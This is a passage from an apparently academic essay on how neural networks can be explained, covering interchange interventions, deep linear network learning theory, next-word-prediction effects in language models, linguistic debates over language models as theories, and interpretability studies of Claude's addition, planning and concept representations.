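A simple account may explain more than a better-fitting one. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the equality account except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. An account that included this exception would score 100%. The simpler account would score slightly lower, but it gives us a standard for calling the odd answer a mistake, in which the network represented two different objects as the same. A network can misrepresent something only if there is such a standard.

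### Prediction, control, compression and generality

Méloux and colleagues discuss a less demanding, pragmatic view, that it doesn't matter how many explanations pass as long as each one helps people predict and control the network. They compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different things but predict the same results.

In an earlier dispute about interchange interventions, Makelov and colleagues argued that some of these interventions work by activating a pathway that is normally dormant, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanation still allows one to predict and manipulate the network. That is a good reply if the aim is to steer the network, but control alone doesn't show how the network gets its ordinary answers. In the three-number network, for example, the idle unit gives a researcher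 perfect control over a quantity that the network doesn't use.

Predicting a network's answers is also not enough to explain it. A second copy of the network predicts all its answers, including those to new inputs, but doesn't help anyone understand it. Understanding seems to require a description short enough for a person to use.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, argue that a description can be short without conveying understanding. Johannes Kepler compressed two decades of Tycho Brahe's astronomical records into three laws of planetary motion. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by abbreviating recurring words, but this would have taught nobody anything about planets. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression is a consequence of understanding. Someone who has grasped how the parts of a subject depend on one another can predict many of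 the facts and so doesn't need to store them.

A file that compresses a network's weights is like the stenographer's shorthand. The clock is more like Kepler's laws, because it replaces a long list of sums with a short formula and also predicts the effects of damaging the network. Queloz and Beckmann think people value short principles partly for social reasons, because they are easy to demonstrate and teach. Training that rewards only accurate prediction doesn't favor principles for these reasons, so they expect it to produce what they call "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated for people to follow.

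An account that holds for many separately trained networks is less likely to depend on an accident of one network or one mapping. But comparing networks by their mappings is difficult, because there can be several valid mappings between one network and one account. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) therefore compares simplified versions of the networks, in which a chain with one step per layer replaces the full circuit. Networks can also agree because of the data they share. Disagreement needn't refute an account of any one network, because networks can learn different algorithms for the same task, such as the clock and the pizza for modular addition.

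### Does the test require a theory first?

An interchange test requires a stated hypothesis. Without one, a researcher who copied activity from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) and got 12 would have no prediction to compare it with. Learned alignments need the hypothesis even more, because the computer adjusts the mapping to match the hypothesis's predictions. The method can find where the network represents *a* + *b* only after someone suggests looking for it.

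The hypothesis only has to come before the test, so it can come long after training. A researcher may get it from a cluster tree, a pattern in the weights, or an older theory of the task. If the hypothesis came from studying the network's activity on some inputs, the test should use different ones.

A higher-level account doesn't have to be a set of symbolic rules. A causal model needs variables and functions that connect them, but the variables can be continuous quantities, such as an angle, and the functions can be sums or averages. Geiger, Harding and Icard deliberately leave open what counts as an algorithm and include neural networks among their examples. The account must, however, divide the process into parts whose effects one can predict separately. If a network had no such parts at any level of detail, the only account that could pass this kind of test would be the trivial one, the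 whole network itself.

So far, people have mostly come up with the candidate algorithms themselves. Méloux and colleagues observe that there is no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test, and the number of possible algorithms is enormous.

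## Can the explanation come from the task and the training instead?

Some researchers look for the higher-level theory in the task, the data and the training procedure that produced the network, instead of guessing at algorithms to test. Such a theory usually consists of equations and statistics rather than symbolic rules. Like a classical competence theory, it can be written before the network is trained, but it doesn't have to specify how to solve the task.

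Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, and that students learn to understand such code in an ordinary course. But the trained network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels they understand how it tells a cat from a dog.

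They think this may be a lasting difference, because some knowledge has no short description. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. People have long tried to write a comparable list for the board game Go, but nobody has succeeded. Everyday knowledge is similar. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and one in a famous song is red. No principle yields these facts, so a network has to store them. Researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the compressed versions were unreadable.

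Lillicrap and Kording conclude that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work before they ask how it works. They also think a network's architecture, learning rule and measure of error are more useful to know than its finished weights. Someone who knows those three things can build variants for other tasks, while the weights help mainly with the task the network already does.

They suggest a demanding test for any description of a trained network: whether a programmer could use it to build an equally good network without training. The clock algorithm could pass this test for modular addition, since someone could set the weights from its formulas. So the difficulty with Go comes from the task, and trained networks in general may be easier to describe.

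The test also requires more than a competence theory has to provide. No principle shortens the list of English irregular verbs very much, and a person who knows only the rule "add -ed" cannot produce "went". The rule is still true and useful for the other verbs. Likewise, a short account of how a network organizes its knowledge could be correct even if it left out every fact about balloons.

### A network that learns categories

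Appealing to training explains little unless we can derive something from it. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) does this for a very simple network. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and has to produce the item's properties, such as being able to fly. It has one hidden layer and no thresholds, so each unit's activation is the weighted sum of its inputs. Researchers call this a deep linear network.

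A hidden layer changes how a linear network learns but adds nothing to what it can compute. Two layers of linear weights are equivalent to one, just as multiplying a number by 2 and then by 3 is the same as multiplying it by 6.

Saxe and colleagues use a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose as an example. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the two animals share four properties, such as moving and eating, and that the two plants share four others, such as having roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. A property counts as 1 if the item has it and 0 otherwise.

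A standard method called singular value decomposition splits this table of items and properties into components. Each component links a pattern over the items to a pattern over the properties, and has a strength. For the distinction between animals and plants, we give each animal a score of 0.5 and each plant a score of −0.5, so that the squares of the scores add up to 1. For each property, we then add up the scores of the items that have it. The eight shared properties get 1 or −1, and the four individual ones get 0.5 or −0.5. The strength is the square root of the sum of the squares:

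strength of animal–plant = √(8 × 1² + 4 × 0.5²) = √9 = 3

For the distinction between the canary and the salmon, the scores are 0.71 and −0.71, and the plants get 0. The two scores cancel for every property the animals share, which leaves only flying and swimming:

strength of canary–salmon = √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1

The broad distinction is stronger because it involves more items and properties. The table has two other components, one for what is true of the four items on average, with strength 3, and one for the oak and the rose, with strength 1.

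### Why broad distinctions come first

Saxe and colleagues assume that training is slow, that the weights start small and random, and that the inputs are nearly uncorrelated. Under these conditions, the network learns each component separately. Let *s* be the strength of a component and *a* the amount of it the network has learned so far, which starts near 0 and ends at *s*.

Every component has to pass through two layers of weights. If its size in each layer is *w*, then *a* = *w*². Training changes each layer in proportion to the remaining error, *s* − *a*, and to the size of the component in the other layer. With time in suitable units, this gives:

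rate of change of *w* = *w*(*s* − *a*)

rate of change of *a* = 2*w* × rate of change of *w* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

While *a* is still tiny, it grows at a rate of about 2*s* times its own size. A strong component therefore pulls ahead, much as money does at a higher rate of interest. The full solution, for a starting value *a*₀, is:

*a*(*t*) = *s* *e*^(2*st*) / (*e*^(2*st*) − 1 + *s*/*a*₀)

The table shows this applied to the two components, starting from 0.001. The last column is the sum of all the components, which is the network's answer to whether a salmon can fly.

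| Training time | Animal–plant (final value 3) | Canary–salmon (final value 1) | Output for "a salmon can fly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 1.5 | 2.19 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

The stronger component gets halfway at time 1.33 and the weaker one at time 3.45. At time 2 the network separates animals from plants almost perfectly but hardly distinguishes a canary from a salmon. In a network without a hidden layer, the rate of change is *s* − *a*, so every component gets halfway at about time 0.69, whatever its strength. The order of learning therefore depends on both the data and the hidden layer.

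The last column shows an error that the network could not have copied from its examples, because none included a flying salmon. One of the four items flies, so the average component contributes 0.25 to the answer. The animal–plant component adds another 0.25 because the flying item is an animal. The canary–salmon component eventually subtracts 0.5, but until then the network's output suggests that the salmon might fly. Saxe and colleagues compare this error to children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones. They prove that a network without a hidden layer never makes such errors.

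Children also tend to learn broad categories before narrow ones, and so do some networks that are not linear. NETtalk's early babbling fits this pattern. An earlier simulation that Saxe and colleagues discuss separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and then the individual species. *Semantic Relatedness Emerges in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Designed for Object Recognition* reports that image networks arranged objects in a hierarchy much like WordNet, a database of word meanings, although nobody had given them any relations between concepts. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes a similar hierarchy in language models to word co-occurrence. The linear theory offers an explanation for such results, but its proofs don't cover these more complicated networks.

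Deep linear networks also do not always learn broad distinctions before fine ones. Saxe and colleagues describe data in which the groups within a broad category differ so much that a narrower distinction is stronger than the broad one. The network then learns the narrower distinction first.

In this theory, a category is a direction along which items have positions, so a sparrow can be a more typical bird than a penguin. The theory contains no symbols or rules. It derives behaviour from facts about the data and a general principle of learning, as Seidenberg wanted explanatory theories to do. A researcher can work out the strengths and the order of learning before training the network.

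### Regularities that the input statistics hide

A linear network can only learn from correlations between its inputs and its outputs, and some tasks have none. In *Trading Spaces* (1997), Andy Clark and Chris Thornton distinguish regularities that are visible in the statistics of the original inputs from those that become visible only after recoding. Exclusive or is a simple example of the second kind. The table gives the share of cases in which the correct output is 1, first for the two inputs and then for the two hidden units of the counting network.

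| Unit | Output is 1 when the unit is on | Output is 1 when the unit is off |
|---|---|---|
| Left input | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Right input | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Hidden unit for "at least one" | 2/3 | 0 |
| Hidden unit for "both" | 0 | 2/3 |

Neither input alone helps predict the answer, but each hidden unit's activation does, and a single output unit can combine the two activations to get every case right. The regularity depends on how the inputs relate, and the hidden units recode the inputs so that a unit can respond to that relation directly.

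Clark and Thornton think that such tasks are common, and that they are hard because there are unlimited possible recodings and the statistics don't indicate which one to try. In their view, learners usually need help, for example from codes they developed earlier on simpler problems.

Modular addition is a task of this kind. Knowing only that the first number is 5 leaves all 113 answers equally likely. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied still learned a useful code, the circles, so training can sometimes produce a recoding without help from simpler tasks. But the linear theory can't explain why the network learned circles, because the theory relies on correlations and this task has none. A theory of training that covers such tasks would have to predict which of the possible recodings training tends to produce.

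### Explanation by trajectories

Connectionists also asked whether equations like these can explain anything psychological. Van Gelder (1991), in *Connectionism and Dynamical Explanation*, argues that they can. He starts from John Haugeland's three kinds of scientific explanation. Scientists may show that an event follows from a general law. They may point to a structure, as when the shape of an eggshell explains why it resists pressure on its ends. Or they may describe how parts work together, as in an account of a car engine.

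Van Gelder adds dynamical explanation, which describes a system by a set of quantities and how they change together. Each possible combination of values is a point in an abstract space, and the system's history is a path through that space. A pendulum needs only two quantities, the position and the velocity of its bob. The quantities don't have to correspond to parts. Van Gelder points out that a mechanic can't remove an engine's revolutions per minute the way they can remove its carburettor.

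In a network the quantities are usually the activations of the units. The attractor account of deep dyslexia is an explanation of this type. So is van Gelder's account of how the past-tense network handles "bid", which doesn't change in the past tense. The verb's input pattern lies close to those of similar irregular verbs, and the network maps nearby inputs to nearby outputs. This explanation doesn't require identifying a part of the network that stores a rule for verbs like "bid".

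According to van Gelder, such an account of a network also explains human psychology if the network serves as a model of whatever produces the human behaviour and the modeller claims or assumes that both change in the same way at some abstract level. The units don't have to stand for neurons. The model should come with a commentary specifying which of its features count. This answers Green's complaint about a network with exactly 326 units, because the modeller can state in the commentary that the number is irrelevant.

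The two conditions identify what kind of claim a modeller is making, but they don't make it true. A modeller can wrongly assume that people and the network follow similar paths. The assumption needs separate evidence, such as errors that both make at the same stage of learning.

Van Gelder also warns against confusing how a network's dynamics produce its behavior with how the network came to have those dynamics. Both explanations can use paths and equations, but the attractors concern changes in activation as a network reads a word, and the curves for animals and plants concern changes in the weights during training.

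### What next-word training predicts

The best-known attempt to predict a large model's behaviour from its training is *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). Autoregression here means predicting the next word of a text from the words before it. McCoy and colleagues work at Marr's top level, but they start from the problem the model was trained to solve. A language model may be asked to decode a cipher, although it was trained mostly to predict words in Internet text. They compare this mismatch to human back pain, which occurs partly because the spine evolved in animals that walked on four legs.

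One of their tasks is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter by the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". A model that chooses the most probable answer has to maximize a product of two factors:

probability of the input given the answer × probability of the answer as ordinary text

For a perfect decoder the second factor makes no difference, because only one answer fits the input. But a network's estimate of the first factor is never perfect. Suppose the hidden word is "chanted", and the network estimates the first factor as 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.1 for "changed". If "changed" is 20 times as likely in that sentence, its product is larger (0.1 × 20 = 2, against 0.9 × 1 = 0.9), and the network gives the wrong word. GPT-4 made this substitution in a sentence about names that people chanted for security reasons.

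McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that language models would be more accurate when the correct answer is likely text, and when the task is common on the Internet, even if a rarer version is no more complicated. They expected the probability of the input to matter less. They tested five models, and GPT-4, then one of the strongest, gave these results:

| Task | Accuracy in the favourable case | Accuracy in the unfavourable case |
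|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list of words | 97% if the answer is a likely sentence | 53% if it is an unlikely one |
| Decoding a shift cipher | 50% or more for shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common ones | Under 3% for every other shift |
| Translating into Pig Latin, a children's code | 42% for the most common variant | 23% for a rare variant |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | 21% if the input is a likely sentence | 11% if it is an unlikely one |

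The predictions could easily have failed. A person who can undo a shift of 13 can undo a shift of 12 by the same method, so a competence theory of ciphers gives no reason to compare the two. The theory of training does give a reason, because a shift of 13 is over 100 times as common online as a shift of 12. Other models fit the predictions less well. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, and Gemini 1.0 scored close to zero on all of them.

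These figures are now out of date. A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model with additional training in solving problems step by step. The model did about equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks, although differences reappeared when the tasks were harder. The probability of the answer still had a large effect. On the shift cipher, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The model also tended to produce more intermediate text before giving an unlikely answer.

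*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reports that a later reasoning model, o3-mini, decoded between 93.6% and 98.4% of words across all 25 shifts, depending on how much reasoning its settings allowed. So the large gap between common and rare shifts had nearly disappeared. The test used only high-probability words, so it doesn't show whether unlikely answers were still harder.

McCoy and colleagues think the o1-preview results support their approach, since training for reasoning should improve performance and training on next-word prediction should leave some of the old errors. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If we attribute improvements to one kind of training and remaining errors to the other, almost any score will fit, just as almost any behaviour fits a competence theory with enough performance factors. To avoid this, the theory would have to predict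 in advance how large each effect will be for a given mixture of training.

### A mechanics of learning

A more ambitious programme aims at quantitative predictions. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of how networks learn is emerging, and propose to call it learning mechanics. They base this on five kinds of work:

- simplified cases that researchers can solve exactly, including deep linear networks;
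- extreme cases, such as infinitely wide networks, that make the mathematics easier;
- simple laws found by experiment, such as those that relate a model's performance to its scale;
- theories of settings such as the learning rate, which builders otherwise choose by trial and error;
- behaviour that recurs in very different networks and tasks.

They compare deep linear networks to the hydrogen atom, which physicists can solve exactly and use to think about more complicated atoms. They want the theory to start from the basic facts of training and make predictions that experiments can refute. It would mostly describe averages and other summary statistics, and they say it should not try to describe everything.

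Simon and colleagues write that present understanding is primitive and that theory plays little part in everyday practice. But they think the difficulty is complexity, since nothing about training is hidden. Researchers can record every weight at every step and repeat the whole process as often as they like.

Lillicrap and Kording had doubted that the physics of gases was a good guide here. Temperature and pressure can summarize a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas a brain cell may be unique and carry the effects of experiences going back to birth. This is a strong objection to summarizing what a brain or network has learned, but a much weaker one to learning mechanics, which could predict how fast a network's average error will fall without listing what it has learned.

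Simon and colleagues expect to work alongside researchers in mechanistic interpretability. They call that field the biology of deep learning and learning mechanics its physics. Interpretability researchers would study the particular mechanisms inside networks, and a theory of training could help put that work on firmer foundations.

### The same training, different networks

The deep linear theory itself shows that the architecture and training examples don't always determine a network's hidden representations. Saxe and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on the same examples. When both networks started from small random weights, their individual units responded differently, but the similarities between hidden activation vectors for different inputs were nearly identical in the two networks. When both started from large random weights, these similarities also differed,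 although the networks still gave the same outputs.

The theory explains this. Small starting weights lead to a solution with nearly the smallest weights that can do the task, and all solutions with the smallest weights have the same similarities between hidden vectors. This may also be why Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks agreed so well. But the equations fix the hidden vectors only up to a rotation, so they don't determine what any particular unit does.

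The frequencies in the modular-addition network raise the same difficulty. Suppose we relabel every number by multiplying it by 5 and taking the remainder modulo 113. Addition still works, but a wave with one frequency becomes a wave with another. A suitable multiplier can turn any frequency into any other, so nothing in the task favors frequency 14 over frequency 15. A theory of training might explain why the network uses waves and why it needs only a few, but which frequencies it uses must depend on the particular training examples and starting weights.

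The length of training also matters. In grokking, a network's answers to the training pairs stay the same while a general method replaces the stored answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that networks typically become less complex inside during this change. That may help explain why the network ends up using the general method, but someone who doesn't know how long a network was trained still has to examine it to find out which method it uses.

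The complete training recipe, including the random starting weights and the order of the examples, determines the network exactly. But the only general way to get from that recipe to the network is to run the training again, which produces the same unexplained weights. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) makes a similar point, that even when researchers know an artificial network's connections, learning rule and entire training history, they still face the question of what it would mean to understand it.

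A theory of training can still supply hypotheses for experiments on a particular network. For example, the theory implies that a fully trained copy of the network for the canary, salmon, oak and rose has a direction in its hidden layer that separates animals from plants. If a researcher replaces the oak's value on that direction with the salmon's, the equations predict that the network will give the oak all four shared animal properties and none of the shared plant ones, and that its output for the oak's bark will fall from 1 to 0.5. The researcher has to locate the direction separately in each copy because the random starting weights put it in a different place each time.

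## How much of this holds for large language models?

The network that learned about canaries and oaks had four items to tell apart, and a few equations predicted what it would learn first. A large language model has billions of weights and learns from a vast amount of text. It writes grammatical sentences about almost anything, which raises the question of whether a system that masters language thereby explains language. People often confuse this with the question of how much of the system's workings researchers have managed to describe.

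### Is a language model a theory of language?

Green doubted that a network explains anything just because it works. Linguists are now arguing over the same question about large language models, which work far better than the networks he discussed.

Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull (2023), in the newspaper essay *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, deny that language models explain anything about language. In their example, someone who expects an apple to fall when she opens her hand has made a prediction, which may be correct. To explain the fall, she has to add that any such object would fall because of gravity. Likewise, a linguist has to explain why human languages have the grammars they have and not others. For instance, no known language makes a sentence negative by putting "not" after the third word, whatever that word is. Chomsky and his co-authors think a language model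 could learn impossible languages, such as one with that rule, as easily as possible ones. If so, its success with English doesn't explain why people speak languages like English.

Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training small GPT-2 networks on altered versions of English. Some versions shuffled the words, and others put the marker for singular or plural four words after the verb. The networks learned these languages less well than ordinary English, so they do not learn everything equally easily. Researchers still have to work out why the counting rule is harder for the networks and whether it is hard for people for the same reason.

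Steven Piantadosi takes the opposite side in *Modern Language Models Refute Chomsky's Approach to Language* (2023). He regards the models as genuine theories because they are precise, can be run, and make predictions that can be compared with what people say and accept. On this view, training searches an enormous family of possible theories for one that fits the data. He also argues that the models learned grammar without any built-in principles of grammar, which Chomsky had long considered necessary.

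A language model could refute a claim about what is learnable without explaining how anyone learns it. Similarly, a bird refutes the claim that nothing heavier than air can fly, but it is not a theory of flight. Even the refutation needs a qualification, since large models train on far more words than a child ever hears.

Roni Katzir's reply, *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2023), returns to the distinction between competence and performance. A grammar separates what is grammatical from what is likely, whereas a language model outputs only probabilities. If each word of a grammatical ten-word sentence has a probability of 0.1, the whole sentence has a probability of one in ten billion. An ungrammatical pair of words with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001 is a million times as likely. Linguists can reduce this problem by comparing sentences that differ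 only in the point at issue, such as "the keys to the cabinet are" and "the keys to the cabinet is". This helps them test what a model has learned, but they have to supply the idea of grammaticality themselves.

Marco Baroni (2022) takes a more qualified position in *On the Proper Role of Linguistically-Oriented Deep Net Analysis in Linguistic Theorizing*. He treats an untrained architecture as a general theory of language, because its design makes some patterns easier to learn than others. Training it on a particular language then turns it, in his view, into a grammar of that language. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald (2025) claim less in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models*. They think language models can serve as model systems, and as working proof that a learner can acquire language through graded, statistical patterns, but don't replace linguistic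 theory. Their idea of a model system is close to McCloskey's comparison of networks to laboratory animals.

Much of the disagreement is about the word "theory":

| Position | What a theory has to do | What a language model is |
|---|---|---|
| Chomsky and co-authors | Explain why human language is as it is and not otherwise | A device that predicts text |
| Piantadosi | Make precise predictions that fit the data better than its rivals do | A theory, and a successful one |
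| Baroni | Make explicit predictions, including about what is easy to learn | A general theory before training, a grammar after it |
| Futrell and Mahowald | Describe and explain the structure of language | A system to study while building theories |

Green's LOGINET2 would have been a theory of inference by Piantadosi's standard, though perhaps a poor one. Even a complete list of a model's weights would not be a theory of language by Chomsky's standard. Chomsky's standard is closer than Piantadosi's to what this debate has meant by a competence theory, but it is stricter, because a competence theory of one network only has to describe how that network solves its task. Whether a language model can be described this way depends on what researchers find inside it.

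### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to look inside a commercial model. It studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model's individual units are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million "features". Each feature is active only occasionally, and many match something a person can name, such as Texas or a number ending in 6.

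For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph of which features were active and how strongly each one affected the others, then remove the unimportant parts and group similar features by hand. This attribution graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, they suppress or activate the features in Claude itself and see whether its output changes as they would expect from the graph.

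When the prompt is 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths that run in parallel:

1. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
2. The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

An estimate of 92 and a final digit of 5 together give 95. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate off by less than five identifies the right one. Here, 92 is three away from 95 and seven away from 85.

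The features that respond to pairs, such as "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9", work like entries in a memorized addition table. Some step of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a unit adds up one contribution from each number and turns on if its total input is above zero. Then:

total for (1, 4) + total for (2, 3) = total for (1, 3) + total for (2, 4)

Both sides contain the same four contributions. If the unit turns on for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one total on the right must be positive. The unit therefore also turns on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it cannot respond only to sums of 5. A network without a hidden layer cannot compute exclusive or for the same reason. The model has to detect particular pairs first and then combine them.

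Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The graph for that prompt contained the same features as before, and no carrying. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums separately. So a language model's description of its own method may be false even if it accurately summarizes how people describe doing the task.

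### Why a textbook theory would have misdescribed it

Someone who wrote the competence theory first would probably have written the one that Claude recited. That theory is correct about which function Claude computes. It is also correct about how Claude gets the last digit, because both the recited method and the one Claude actually uses take that digit from memorized sums of single digits. It is wrong about how Claude computes the other digits.

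The carry is the clearest difference. A researcher could look for the carried 1 with an interchange intervention that copies it from a run on 36 + 59 into a run on 32 + 51. If the theory were true, the answer would rise from 83 to 93. The attribution graph contains no part that stores a carry, so there is nothing suitable to copy. A researcher who allowed very complicated mappings might find one anyway, which would be worse than finding nothing.

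The two accounts also predict different mistakes. A pupil who believes that 3 + 5 is 7 will get both 36 + 59 and 30 + 50 wrong, but not 34 + 61. If Claude's features for adding a number near 36 to one near 60 were faulty, and no other features compensated, we would expect errors on 36 + 59 and 34 + 61, but not on 30 + 50.

Interventions supported the division into paths. Suppressing the features for a last digit disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate mostly intact, and suppressing the rough features did the reverse. The model's answers are harder to interpret. With the 6 suppressed, it confidently answered 98. The column method would also give 98 if the 6 had turned into a 9, but choosing the number ending in 8 nearest to 92 would give 88. So "estimate plus last digit" is a simplification, and the effects on the internal features support it better than this answer does. The full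 graph also has a path of medium precision, which may explain why the model answered 98 instead of 88.

The last-digit features were also active well outside arithmetic. One of them, the feature for 6 and 9, was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation started at minute 6 and previous ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal was founded ends in 9, so the year of volume 36 ends in 5, and the model correctly predicted 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The shared feature is the kind of common cause that Davies's test for tacit knowledge requires, at least for one entry in the addition table.

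In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that language models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. The remainders fit a version of the clock algorithm from modular addition. Some of Claude's features, such as those for numbers that start with 95, don't fit that algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark's description and the one of Claude agree that the models combine rough size with exact remainders, and neither includes a carry.

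### What share of prompts the method explains

The addition case is one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing, and that their published examples are a biased sample.

Some of the failures have known causes. The substitute network replaces the hidden units but copies the attention patterns, which move information between words, directly from the original, so the graph leaves out any step that happens in attention. For example, the model correctly answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph shows that it chose the letter next to the right answer, but not how it identified 1945 as right. The features also reproduce the original activity imperfectly,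 and the researchers represent what is missing as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with garbled spelling, almost every node for the garbled text was an error node. The graphs also show only active features, so they can miss cases where the model's behavior depends on one feature keeping another switched off.

A graph also explains the answer to only one prompt, while the clock explains a whole task. For two-digit addition, the researchers came closer to explaining the whole task by plotting the features' responses to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Nobody can list all the prompts about state capitals, let alone all those that involve reasoning.

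When the method works, it can correct researchers' expectations. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude to improvise rhyming poems, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of a line. But after a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude changed the earlier words of the line so that it could end in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting a different planned word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, so Claude may not always plan, or the method may miss some plans.

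They see this as an argument for studying a model with as few assumptions as possible, because finding the right hypothesis is often the hardest part. Clark gave the same reason for training first. They also admit they did not write down their guesses beforehand, so their impression that they would not have thought of these mechanisms is subjective.

The graphs often show several mechanisms contributing to one answer. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude goes from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". But a direct connection from Dallas to Austin also contributed to the original answer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes such mixtures as typical, with memorized fragments and shallow shortcuts working alongside more general principles.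 A competence theory that describes only one of the mechanisms may therefore be true of the model and still fail to predict what the model does when that mechanism breaks down.

### Concepts the model could put into words

A newer method looks for intermediate results instead of tracing every step. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, another Anthropic paper, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) ask which words a hidden activation vector would make the model more likely to say, now or later in the text.

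To find out, they calculate how a tiny change in one layer's activity would alter the activity in the last layer, and average the result over 1,000 texts. This gives a table of numbers *J* for each layer. The model already has a table *U* that turns its last layer's activity into a score for every word. For a hidden activation vector *h*, leaving out a step that rescales the numbers:

word scores = *U* × *J* × *h*

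Gurnee and colleagues call this the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table like *J*. Averaging matters because a concept may lead to a word in one text for reasons peculiar to that text. The average keeps what the activity generally disposes the model to output. About 25 words typically stand out at any moment. They call the part of the activity that these words account for the J-space.

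For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers exchanged the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They ran five kinds of test, mostly on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Question | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model report the concept? | Told to think of a sport, it has "soccer" in the lens; exchanged for "rugby", it reports rugby | Exchanging only the J-space part of a concept put the new one among the top five answers in 59% of trials; exchanging the rest did so in 5% |
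| Can it hold a concept in mind on request? | It works out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting | The lens shows "nine" and then "seven"; without an instruction, target concepts almost never appear |
| Does it reason with the concept? | "Spider" exchanged for "ant" | The answer changed as predicted in 70% of two-step questions |
| Can different processes use the same concept? | "France" exchanged for "China" in questions about capital, language and continent | 76 of 192 trials succeeded, or 101 with a change of double strength |
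| Do routine tasks do without it? | "Spanish" exchanged for "French" after a Spanish passage | The model names a French author but continues the passage in Spanish |

They also tested whether the rest of the activity could have the same effect, which a cluster tree or a probe could not have shown. For two-step questions, they found the direction for an unspoken concept without using the lens, then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part was small but changed the answer in 61% of trials. The much larger remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they prevented it from affecting the J-space later on.

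The results partly support symbolic theories. The model uses one representation of France to answer several different questions, much as a symbol keeps its meaning in different expressions. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers of a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which matches the standard order of operations. So a theory of the order of operations might describe the model quite well even if a theory of carrying digits does not. But swapping concepts failed in most of the 192 trials at normal strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Either the model handles small numbers elsewhere, or the lens does not find the right directions for them.

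The lens can return only words, and in its basic form only those that are a single item in the model's vocabulary, so it would miss the "alien" categories that Clark expected networks to develop. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. The lens also shows that 21 came before 42, but not how the model added 4 and 17 to get 21.

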